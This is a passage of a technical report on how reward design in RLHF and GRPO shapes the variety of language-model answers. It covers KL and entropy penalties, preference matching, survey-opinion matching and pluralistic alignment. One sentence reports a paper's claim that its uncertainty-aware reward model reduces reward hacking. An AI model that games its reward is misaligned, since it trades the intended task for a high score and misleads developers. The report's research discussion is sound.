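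Rater spread can also affect the policy unhelpfully through the division. When the reward for a response is random, as Vojnovic and Yun allow, GRPO with groups of two favours whichever response scores higher more often. In the college adviser example, mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 1.2 on average, but 80% of students would rather not hear about it. If leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone and a randomly chosen student scores each response, the mention scores lower 80% of the time. Its expected normalised reward against the omission is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so GRPO trains the chatbot to leave the grant out. Without the division, the chatbot would learn to mention it.

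The simplest remedy is to subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) does this because its rewards measure degrees of quality, which the division would distort. Another option is to divide by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch of prompts, which preserves the relative sizes of the prompts' reward gaps.

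Without the division, the rewards for a prompt whose answers are nearly tied have little influence on the update, and the KL term dominates it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, consider this a fault in models that act over many steps because it makes their reasoning generic, so they train only on the prompts with the most varied rewards. Staying close to the reference model seems harmless for a request that already gets several good stories. A filter like theirs would remove such requests from training.

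### Replacing the KL penalty with entropy

If developers want the policy to reproduce the 70 to 30 split, they can ask which penalty would have that effect. Xiao and colleagues define a preference-matching policy as one with

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum runs over all responses. For two responses this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the policy recommends coffee 70% of the time.

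To find the penalty, they add an unknown function R of the response's own probability to its reward and maximise

Σ πᵢ · ( rᵢ + R(πᵢ) )

over probabilities that add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each πᵢ must have the same value, so rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) is a constant. A preference-matching policy has rᵢ = ln πᵢ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + πR′(π) = −ln π + constant.

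The left side is the derivative of π · R(π), and integrating both sides gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants don't affect which policy is best, because C₁ adds the same amount for every policy and C₂/π, when averaged, adds C₂ for each possible response. The remaining term, −ln π, averages to the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. So the policy matches preferences if training maximises the expected reward plus the entropy, with the entropy given a weight of exactly one and the reference model no longer in the objective. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty of this form produces this match.

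Removing it can make a policy give mostly bad answers. Suppose a question has one good answer and 1,000 bad ones, and people prefer the good answer to each bad one 99 times in 100. Together, the bad answers have 1,000/99, or about ten times, the weight of the good one, so a preference-matching policy gives the good answer only 9% of the time. Any question has far more than 1,000 possible bad answers. When Xiao and colleagues tried the plain method on a small model, OPT-1.3B, the model wrote unreadable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of next words it was choosing among at each step, was about 2,340, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty.

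They therefore apply the entropy term only where the reference model's probability is at least a threshold α, and keep the KL penalty elsewhere. They prove that the policy then matches preferences among the responses above the threshold. But their experiments use thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and hardly any whole answer of ordinary length has a probability that high, so the rule presumably works token by token (a token is a word or part of one). In that case, the best policy is proportional to exp(r) times the product of the reference probabilities of the response's tokens that fall below α. The policy then matches people's preferences between two responses only if that product is the same for both.

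Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but control its influence separately. The KL penalty is the sum of two parts, one that rewards entropy and one that rewards responses the reference model finds likely. Giving them separate weights, α for entropy and β for closeness to the reference, makes the best policy proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

When α = β, this is the ordinary optimum. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, if the reference model recommends coffee 10% of the time, the policy does so 65% of the time, which is much closer to 70% than the 21% in the table. But this setting protects less against nonsense, because a text that is 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely than a good answer under the reference model is now penalized by a factor of only 10¹⁰. In practice, Slocum and colleagues got their best results with α somewhere between the usual β and 1.

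Whether a developer should want a matching policy depends on why people disagree. Xiao and colleagues recommend one only for prompts that have no single correct answer. If 5% of raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a policy that matched them would give the wrong capital in one answer out of 20. Slocum and colleagues add that if disagreement is random error, favouring the majority works like a vote and removes the noise. The reward gap is the same in either case, so the developer needs another way to tell which kind of prompt it is.

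A policy that matches the reward can still fail to match what people would choose. In the earlier example, two halves of a population rank the three answers about meat in opposite orders, so all three have the same reward. A matching policy therefore gives the survey answer a third of the time, although it is nobody's first choice.

### Rewards that depend on how common an answer is

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to maximising expected reward itself. In a simple policy with one logit per response, each logit changes at a rate of π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), so if two answers have the same above-average reward, the logit of the more common one rises faster.

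Suppose a policy gives two right answers 50% and 30% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and training has no KL penalty. When the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the right ones are at about 78% and 21%, although their rewards are equal. The imbalance keeps growing, but ever more slowly, because the advantages of both right answers shrink as the wrong answer disappears. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which overstates it in this case. A KL penalty would restore the 5 to 3 ratio if training reached the optimum, but when the penalty's weight β is small, a real run may stop long before that.

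The correction divides the reward for an outcome by the policy's current probability of producing it. A rare outcome then receives a larger reward each time it occurs, which exactly offsets its lower frequency. The policy settles on producing each outcome with probability proportional to its original reward. If the rewards are vote shares of 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for the alternative, the policy recommends coffee 70% of the time.

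Bradley-Terry rewards don't work this way, because Sinha and colleagues' result uses the reward itself rather than its exponential. With rewards of 0.85 and 0, the policy always recommends coffee. If the reward model scored both responses 10 points higher, the policy would recommend coffee only 52% of the time. The constant C(x), which made no difference under the KL penalty, now changes the policy. Using exp(r) as the reward would fix this, since adding a constant to r multiplies both rewards by the same factor, which cancels.

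The practical version estimates each answer's probability from the group, which fails for groups of two. If both answers recommend coffee, the estimate is 1 and the rewards stay the same. If they differ, each has an estimated probability of one half, so both rewards double and the same answer still has the higher reward.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO distorts a wide class of such rewards. In one example, a response's reward is twice the target share of its answer, minus the fraction of the other responses in the group that give the same answer. Maximising the group's average reward would make the policy match the target. But in a group of two, responses that agree receive the same penalty, and subtracting the group's average cancels it. Only the difference in target shares remains, so the majority's answer always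 wins.

Larger groups reduce the error without removing it. For a target of 70 to 30, their formula implies that GRPO settles at 100% for the majority's answer in groups of four, 97% in groups of eight and 90% in very large groups. The error occurs even without the division by the standard deviation. Gao and colleagues instead credit each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, including the penalties it causes for the others, which makes the policy settle at 70%. For a reward of this kind, ordinary GRPO also reaches the target if the developer multiplies the penalty by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), where K is the group size. The multiplier is 7/3 for groups of eight, but no multiplier works for groups of two.

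### Texts and views

With all these formulas, it matters whether the probabilities are assigned to texts or to views. Suppose that there is one way to recommend coffee and nine ways to recommend tea, and that 70% of people prefer the coffee response to any of the nine. A preference-matching policy gives the coffee response a weight of 7 and each tea response a weight of 3, so it recommends coffee only 21% of the time, although 70% of people still prefer it. Economists call this the red bus, blue bus problem, after an example in which painting half the buses a different colour wrongly raises the predicted share of people who travel by bus.

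The ordinary KL penalty avoids the problem. If the reference model recommends each drink half the time, its nine tea responses split that half, and at β = 1 they get exactly 30% together, leaving 70% for coffee. The reference model is therefore a source of bias between views, but it also keeps a view from gaining by having more wordings. Methods that weaken its influence are less effective at preventing that gain. The policy recommends coffee 24% of the time under Slocum and colleagues' objective at α = 1 and β = 0.1, and 10% of the time under GX-Chen and colleagues' rescaled rewards if all ten texts count as good.

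The same distinction matters when interpreting the reference model's biases. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of responses, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is the cause, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Fifty extra tokens with a probability of one half each make a text about 10¹⁵ times less likely. But there are also many more possible wordings at the greater length, so a huge probability ratio between two texts needn't mean that the model strongly favours one view.

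A developer can deal with this by sorting responses into categories and matching each category's share to a target. In *MaD-RL* (2026), the reward for a response includes its category's target share minus the policy's current share for that category, so nine wordings of one answer count together. Sinha and colleagues also define their probabilities over outcomes. Sorting is easy for drinks, prime numbers and multiple-choice questions. For stories, someone has to decide when two are the same, a judgment on which Jain and colleagues' annotators agreed least.

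The choice of categories can also change the result. Suppose a developer wants answers to "Is it wrong to eat meat?" to be split equally between yes, no and the survey. If the developer divides "yes" into "yes, because animals suffer" and "yes, because of the climate", and gives all four categories equal shares, the total for "yes" rises from a third to a half. The total stays the same if the target shares come from asking people which view they hold, because the two new categories divide the old "yes" votes. A developer who has only pairwise comparisons of texts doesn't have those votes.

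## What trained policies have been found to do

The formulas for the best policy assume that training reaches the optimum. Real runs often stop well short of it, and one network has to learn its responses to every prompt at once. Determining how much of a reward's spread ends up in the policy therefore requires experiments as well as the formulas.

A clean experiment would train two copies of one model, each with its own reward, on the same prompts with the same β. The two rewards would rank responses in the same order and differ only in the gaps between scores. The experiment would then sample many responses to each prompt from both copies and compare the distributions. Most published experiments change something else, such as the penalty or the training algorithm. Many also measure only how varied the responses are, which cannot show whether the variety came from the reward.

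### Matching the reward model's preferences

Xiao and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a policy with its reward when they tested their entropy-based method against the ordinary KL penalty. For each test prompt, they sampled two responses and calculated two splits between them, one from the policy's probabilities and one from the rewards. They averaged the KL divergence between the two splits over prompts, so a policy that matched its reward perfectly would score zero.

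The experiments used PPO to train Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with reward models built on the same networks. In the headline results, the distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These two results come from different values of β. Each cell in the table gives the result for the ordinary KL penalty first and the best matching run second.

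| Model | β | Distance from the reward's preferences | Average length in tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 108 → 254 | 1.05 → 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 → 1.46 | 115 → 253 | 1.01 → 0.81 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 131 → 256 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 89 → 241 | 1.84 → 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 → 0.97 | 111 → 255 | 1.79 → 1.41 |
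| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 110 → 229 | 1.85 → 1.71 |

The distance fell in every row, but the policies were still far from matching. If 70% of people preferred coffee and 30% preferred tea, a policy that recommended each drink half the time would have a distance of only 0.09. A policy would have a distance of 1.57 if it always gave one response and the reward model assigned that response a probability of 21%.

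The answers also roughly doubled in length, reaching about 256 tokens in several runs, which appears to be the maximum allowed. The method's entropy bonus probably explains this, because longer answers receive a larger bonus. Length may also explain part of the improvement. A policy's split between two texts tends to be extreme when their lengths differ. If nearly every answer runs to the limit, the lengths rarely differ, so the split becomes less lopsided even if the policy has learned nothing about people's preferences.

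Entropy also fell in every row, although the method rewards it. The figures are presumably averages per token, because they are too small to describe whole answers. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, multiplying entropy per token by answer length gives a total of about 113 for the ordinary policy and 201 for the matching one. Whole answers therefore became less predictable, but largely because they were longer.

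These runs test inheritance by comparing the policy with its reward, but they vary the penalty rather than the reward's gaps. Comparing the rows comes closer to the clean experiment. Xiao and colleagues kept the weight of the KL penalty at 1 and divided the rewards by β, so the rewards at β = 0.1 were ten times those at β = 1. In theory, that should turn a 70 to 30 preference into near-certainty. Under the ordinary penalty, Llama-2-7B's entropy fell only from 1.05 to 0.92, and OPT-1.3B's hardly changed. All of these policies stayed very close to their reference models, so training probably stopped long before the optimum. Average entropy per token is also a crude measure, because a policy could choose coffee every time and still vary its wording.

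### Variety without a reward model

Slocum and colleagues' objective gives entropy and closeness to the reference model separate weights, α and β. They tested it without a reward model by adapting direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on people's comparisons and in theory reaches the same optimum as training against a Bradley-Terry reward under a KL penalty. When α/β is 1, their method is ordinary DPO, and higher ratios flatten the policy's distribution over whole responses.

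The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution over each next token. The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's data and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three measures of variety, and in all nine combinations their method balanced the two better than DPO at a higher temperature. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model often gave the doctor the same name. At a temperature of 1.4, it varied the story more but also produced strings of nonsense. Training with a ratio of 2 gave similar variety while degrading the text much less.

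More varied answers helped the model solve hard mathematics problems when it had many attempts. On hard GSM8K problems, the DPO model found a right answer within 128 attempts 48.8% of the time. Raising its temperature to 1.1 increased this to 54.1%, and training with a ratio of 1.1 gave 58.3%. With a single attempt at the medium problems, however, DPO was right 9.0% of the time and the flatter policy 5.8%. The advantage on hard GSM8K problems disappeared when the researchers used a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens.

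Two further tests are closer to questions of opinion. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the model's confidence was a worse guide to its accuracy after DPO than before training, but higher ratios made it a better guide than it had been before training. This test compares confidence with correctness, so it doesn't measure whether a policy reflects a divided public. In the other test, each model wrote 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass questionnaire, and a language model rated how much each response agreed with the statement. A ratio of 2 produced a wider range of positions than DPO did.

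Slocum and colleagues didn't compare that range with the views of any population. Their theory predicts a proportional match at α = 1, which is a ratio of 10 at their β of 0.1, and they trained policies at ratios up to 11. Their experiments are good evidence that the objective controls diversity, but don't test whether the policy gives each view its share of the vote.

### Survey answers

Gao and colleagues did make that comparison, using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a named country, giving only the letter of the chosen option. They used the reward described in the previous section, which rises with the answer's share in the survey and falls when the response agrees with the rest of its group, and they added no KL penalty. They trained on about 32,000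 combinations of question and country and tested the policy on 510 questions held out from training.

The error is the sum of squared differences between the policy's answer shares and the public's. For example, if the public splits 70 to 30 and a policy always gives the majority's answer, the error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The untrained model's error was 0.197. Ordinary GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.491, and on 97% of the test items at least nine in ten of the policy's samples gave the same answer. With groups of four or eight, GRPO's error was about 0.18, slightly below the untrained model's.

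Team-GRPO, the corrected method that credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to between 0.074 and 0.081 at all three group sizes. A policy that splits 70 to 30 where the public is evenly divided has about the same error. Dividing by the group's standard deviation slightly increased ordinary GRPO's error, to 0.508 in groups of two and 0.207 in groups of four.

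This is the strongest evidence here that a policy can learn to reproduce a division of opinion, including on new questions. It is also an easy case, because the reward contained the survey shares themselves, so no reward model had to learn them from judgements of responses. Each answer was also a single letter, so nobody had to decide whether two texts expressed the same view. Because the reward was identical in every run, the large differences in error came entirely from the training algorithm. A developer could therefore put accurate information about disagreement into the reward and still get a policy that gives the majority's answer nearly every time.

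Gao and colleagues also tried open-ended requests, using 4,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They rewarded each response with a quality score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, increased according to how much the response differed from the others in its group. They then sampled ten responses to each of 400 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts how many of the ten are meaningfully different.

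| Policy | Distinct answers out of ten | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.55 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO policy trained in groups of two gave 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO policy gave six different primes. Increasing the weight of the diversity bonus made ordinary GRPO's responses less varied, as the theory predicts for groups of two. The researchers measured only diversity in these runs. They computed the bonus by comparing texts and didn't check whether requests with more good answers received more varied responses.

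### Removing GRPO's division

A comparison in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* is closer to the clean experiment, because it changes how differences in reward affect the policy. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using GRPO with and without the division by the group's standard deviation. They used 10,000 prompts from chatbot conversations, eight responses per prompt, and Athene-RM-8B as the reward model.

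| Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 31.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing win rate | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers out of ten | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Quality and variety were both higher without the division, which agrees with the argument that the division turns a reward model's small errors into strong training signals. But dropping it restored only 0.2 of the 3.2 distinct answers out of ten that training had removed, or about 6%. The researchers report one run with the division and one without, so chance could account for a gain in variety that small.

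The division mattered much more when the reward included a bonus for variety. This reward multiplied the quality score by the share of the group that a trained classifier judged to be different in meaning. The policy gave 3.35 distinct answers with the division and 5.49 without it, slightly more than before training. Gao and colleagues also multiplied quality by a measure of variety, in groups of eight and without the division, but their policy gave fewer distinct answers after ordinary GRPO than before training. The two studies used different starting models, and Gao and colleagues measured variety by the distance between numerical representations of the texts. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

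Removing the division changes the overall size of the updates as well as the reward's spread, which alters the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. A policy that moved less from its starting point would keep more variety for that reason alone. But quality also rose, so weaker training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Two experiments described earlier in the report have cleaner designs but measured outcomes other than variety. Razin and colleagues, who compressed the gaps between ArmoRM's scores, tracked how quickly the true reward rose. Viswanathan and colleagues, who grouped similar scores, tested their policies on instructions and mathematics. Repeating either experiment with a mix of factual and creative prompts, and counting the distinct answers to each, would come close to settling whether the gaps between reward scores control how varied a policy's answers are.

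### Damping uncertain rewards

Other work uses a reward's uncertainty to change how strongly the policy learns from each response. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating a response will receive. The middle quantile is the reward. The outer ones give an interval, which the researchers adjust on held-out data until it contains about 90% of the true ratings.

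During GRPO, the method treats the width of each response's interval as a sign of noise. It converts the width into a noise variance n, subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards, and calls what remains the signal variance s. (A tiny constant keeps s above zero.) A response with reward r in a group with average r̄ then has the advantage

( s / (s + n) ) · (r − r̄) / √s.

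The first factor is near one for a response with a narrow interval and near zero for one with a very wide interval.

Pan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a brief, practical tip. In a group of four answers with an average score of 9, a concise, useful answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20. Ordinary GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 4 for each of the others, the average noise variance is 28. The rewards have a variance of about 44, so s is 16. The padded answer's advantage then falls to 0.38, as intended, but the useful answer's becomes −0.20, so the policy still learns to avoid it. This happens because the formula keeps the plain average, which the padded answer's score inflates.

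The formula should help when a group of stories are equally good. If their rewards differ by no more than the estimated noise, s and all the advantages are nearly zero. The policy then keeps producing those stories in roughly the same proportions, whereas ordinary GRPO would train it on the reward model's errors.

The published gains concern the reward model. On the half of each test set where its intervals were narrowest, Pan and colleagues' model explained 54% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, 79% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best competing methods. Each method chose its own half, and the halves may differ in how much their ratings vary, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The new method also had the smallest errors on the chosen halves. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking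 and improves alignment, but their experiments include no trained policies, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

Even if the method stabilises training, it damps rewards without representing disagreement. The interval covers the ratings a response might receive, so it can be wide because the model has learned too little to predict them or because people are divided. If the firm yes about eating meat and the survey of both positions each scored one point above their group's average, the method would push the policy less towards the firm yes than towards the survey. A policy that represented the disagreement would instead give both firm answers, or explain that people are split. Down-weighting divisive answers favours responses that people rate consistently, but the update gives the policy no information that people disagree.

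### How alike finished models are

Studying finished models can show how varied their responses are, but it can't easily show why. In the best-known such study, Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the responses into vectors and measured the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity among a model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt combinations. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models returned identical sentences.

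Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts, about 0.1, which they describe in a later version of their paper as only a reference for the scale. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic, a language and a format, so they would be similar even if their ideas differed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

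Much of the similarity, but not all of it, therefore comes from answering the same request. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. The reanalysis also took its baseline from models' responses, so the baseline includes any writing style that models share. Only people's answers to the same prompts could show whether models are unusually uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a small pilot but didn't use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

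The other dispute concerns the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two main clusters of responses, one about a river and one about a weaver. In the reanalysis of metaphors in 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. Fifteen newer models used a river in 80.5% of their responses. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tried.

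The two-cluster description seems to be wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more inventive. If nine in ten responses use the river image, the policy fits this report's definition of mode collapse, unless people would also choose a river that often. The rarer images matter for the remedy because they show that the models can produce alternatives. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for instance by asking the model to avoid what other models would say, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

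Neither study compared models before and after training on a reward, so their measurements of diversity don't show whether the reward reduced it. A model trained only on human writing might also favour rivers.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared models at different stages of training using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and counted how often all ten fell into one cluster. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions before it was trained as an assistant and on 28.5% afterwards. In another family of models, the share was 0.0% for the original model, 1.5% after it learned from example answers and 4.0% after DPO. For Tulu-3, which had both DPO and training on checkable answers, the share was only 0.5%.

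The fall in variety is consistent, but its size depends heavily on the training recipe and on what counts as the same answer. An aligned model's answers formed a single cluster on 40% of all 790 questions when Liu compared pairs of adjacent words, and on 79% when Liu compared numerical representations of the answers. The choice of questions matters even more, because most TruthfulQA questions have a correct answer, and a model that gives it ten times out of ten is behaving well. Liu's concern is that a repeated wrong answer looks confident. A fall in variety on questions with a correct answer would be alarming only if it also happened on requests with many good answers. The comparison also covers whole stages of training, which change much more than the spread of a reward.

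A model could give the same answer every time and still be able to predict that people disagree about it. Ni and colleagues asked language models to predict how human annotators would split. Reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right, made worse predictions on items with high disagreement. These rewards contain no information about how much raters disagree, so the result can't show whether a policy learns that information from a reward that does contain it. One possible explanation for the worse predictions is that long training on problems with a single right answer teaches a model to treat every question as having one. Testing that would require training one copy of a model on checkable problems and another on contested questions, then comparing their predictions of how people divide.

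## Pluralistic alignment and where knowledge of disagreement belongs

If people divide 70 to 30 over a question, a policy can give the two views in those proportions across its answers, set out both views in every answer, or argue for whichever view the user asks to hear. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) treats these as three separate aims for "pluralistic" AI, meaning AI that can represent people's differing values and perspectives. Only the first requires the developer to know how many people hold each view.

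### Three kinds of pluralism

A policy is Overton pluralistic if its answer to a question covers all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, which in political science is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A policy is steerably pluralistic if it can answer faithfully from a perspective the user or developer names, such as a culture or a school of philosophy. It is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

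When asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, an Overton policy always surveys both positions. A steerable policy gives a firm yes if the user requests an animal-rights view and a firm no if the user requests a cattle farmer's. A distributional policy gives firm yes and no answers in the proportions in which people hold those views. A policy can't be both Overton and distributional on the same question unless most people would answer by surveying both positions. Either kind can also be steerable, because steerability concerns only prompts that name a perspective.

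Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. They also allow developers to add restrictions, for instance for safety. Popularity alone is therefore enough, so the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism qualifies unless a developer rules it out. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest stating the support or certainty behind each answer. But an answer can have substantial support and little certainty, as the vaccine claim does.

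### What each aim needs from a reward

An ordinary reward can produce Overton pluralism without any record of how people divide on a question, provided that they like balanced answers. In the opening section's worked example, the survey of views on meat had the same mean rating as the two firm answers, 3 out of 5. If raters gave it a 4 instead and β were 0.1, its odds relative to either firm answer would rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Even if the reference model gave the survey only once in 100 answers, the best policy would give it 99.6% of the time.

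Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found a shift of this kind in Llama 2, a language model from 2023. They asked the original and chat versions 434 controversial questions five times each and used GPT-4 to sort the answers. The original mostly answered yes or no, and its answers varied between attempts. The chat version mostly presented both sides, did so consistently, and wrote about eleven times as much. The comparison reflects all the training that produced the chat version, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Presenting both sides also isn't obviously an improvement for at least one of the questions, which was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

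Steerable pluralism needs a reward that depends on the requested perspective as well as the prompt and the response. Naming the perspective removes much of the disagreement. The firm yes to the question about meat got ratings of 5, 5, 1 and 1 because two raters agreed with it and two didn't. If the raters were asked instead how faithfully it presents an animal-rights view, all four could give it a 5.

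Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that training on ordinary prompts, which name no perspective, reduced steerability. They used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism against collectivism, and trained copies of three language models to favour one end. On new questions, the copies chose that end almost every time, even on topics that training had left out. They also lost the ability to choose the other end when a prompt explicitly told them to. Weakening the KL penalty made them even less steerable.

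Most of the failures occurred because the models could no longer recognise which action matched the requested view, not because they refused. When Dierking and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 a little extra training on matching actions to views, its steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and it largely kept its trained default. The extra exercises were worded similarly to the steering test, which may explain part of the recovery. The original training was also far more one-sided than commercial training, which mixes many goals. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can repair steerability with examples, without changing the reward.

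Distributional pluralism needs a target distribution, and therefore a population to match. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a general chatbot has no obvious population, and that for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people would give each answer. A Bradley-Terry reward encodes vote shares for pairs of responses, but training a policy with the usual KL-penalised objective exaggerates or distorts them.

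### The argument for a reward that shows contestedness

The case for building contestedness into the reward can be put in four steps.

1. Some questions have several reasonable answers, and informed people disagree about which is best.
2. A policy should treat these questions differently from settled ones.
3. A policy learns how to behave from its reward.
4. So the reward should carry the difference between contested and settled questions.

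Contested questions are hard to identify in rating data because disagreement may also come from error or prejudice. Raters catch many of their errors on a second look, but a prejudiced rater will usually stand by the original judgement. If 30 raters in 100 mark down a love story because its couple is gay, the votes have the same variance as a 70 to 30 split over coffee and tea. Developers who treat every such split as reasonable disagreement let the prejudice influence the policy, but they would also lose real minority views if they dismissed minority judgements as prejudice.

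Consensus isn't a safe guide either. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had succeeded in creating AI and aligned it with the values of their time. Many people today would find those values repressive, including values that hardly anyone at the meeting would have questioned.

A narrow pool of raters can hide a disagreement altogether. If the pool leaves out the people who hold a view, drawing larger panels from it won't help. Better recruitment is a good reply to this objection, but it doesn't help with whether vaccines cause autism, a question on which even a representative panel would divide. These objections don't refute the first step, but they mean that a developer can't identify from votes alone which questions that step applies to.

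The second step is plausible too, though "differently" could mean any of the three kinds of pluralism. One objection is that a user wants the best answer, not a sample of opinion. Suppose a policy answers the question about meat in proportion to people's views. A user who gets the answer that 30% of people would give learns nothing about the other 70%. Only somebody who asks many times, or sees many conversations, can observe the proportions. The proportions matter to a researcher who uses a model to simulate a survey, and arguably to a society in which one chatbot advises millions of people. A description of the disagreement seems more useful to the person asking than a random draw from it.

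Open-ended requests are easier because a user who asks for a story about a friend wants one good story and loses nothing if other users get different ones.

A policy produces false balance when it treats a settled question as contested, and this could be common even with a good detector. Suppose 50 prompts in 1,000 are contested, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 45 contested prompts and 95 settled ones, so about two thirds of the balanced answers go to settled questions. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained to detect divisive responses were much less accurate than this detector.

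The third step is only partly true. A policy also learns from pretraining text and examples of good answers, and it follows instructions in each conversation. Lake and colleagues made the original Llama 2 more consistent and more helpful just by placing three worked examples in its prompt. Training on a mean reward also gives the policy no information about how widely people's ratings of a response varied.

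More seriously, the conclusion can be read in two ways, and only one of them follows. Suppose developers give the survey about meat a reward of 5 and each firm answer a 2, and give "Wellington" a 5 and each wrong capital a 1. A policy trained on this reward will learn to survey views on meat and to name the capital directly. But the response spread is large for both questions, 2 for meat and 3.56 for the capital, and if all the raters share this preference for balance, the rater spread is zero for both. Someone who saw only the spreads couldn't tell which question people disagree about.

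The argument therefore supports a reward that favours different kinds of answer on contested and settled questions, but not one whose spread shows which questions are contested. Whoever gives the survey its 5 must already know that the meat question is contested, and developers have tried several places to keep that knowledge.

### Rewarding coverage

One place is a list of the views that a good answer should mention. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train small models this way with GRPO. For each social situation they have a list of reference perspectives. The policy writes its own list and a summary, and its reward is

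a · (references covered / all references) + b · (distinct perspectives / perspectives written) + a small bonus for format,

with a and b fixed weights. A second model judges whether two perspectives match, and each perspective that the policy writes can cover only one reference.

On new situations, the trained Qwen2.5-3B averaged a coverage score of 46.7 out of 100. Before training, the same model scored 27.2 when explicitly prompted for several perspectives. The trained model also scored 37% higher than GPT-OSS 20B, a much larger open model, and 19% higher than a system that merges the answers of several community-specific models. Its score fell as the number of reference views grew, from 54.6 with five to 42.3 with ten.

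A language model generated the references, which Fu and colleagues call human perspectives, and people then reviewed them. The researchers also had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five. The policy thus learns to cover the views a language model would list, and it is never trained on a situation with only one reasonable view. The reward also doesn't penalise unreasonable views. If an answer covers all five references and adds a distinct crank theory, both fractions stay at 1. Sorensen and colleagues' definition excludes such an answer because the theory lies outside the window.

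### A target kept apart from the reward

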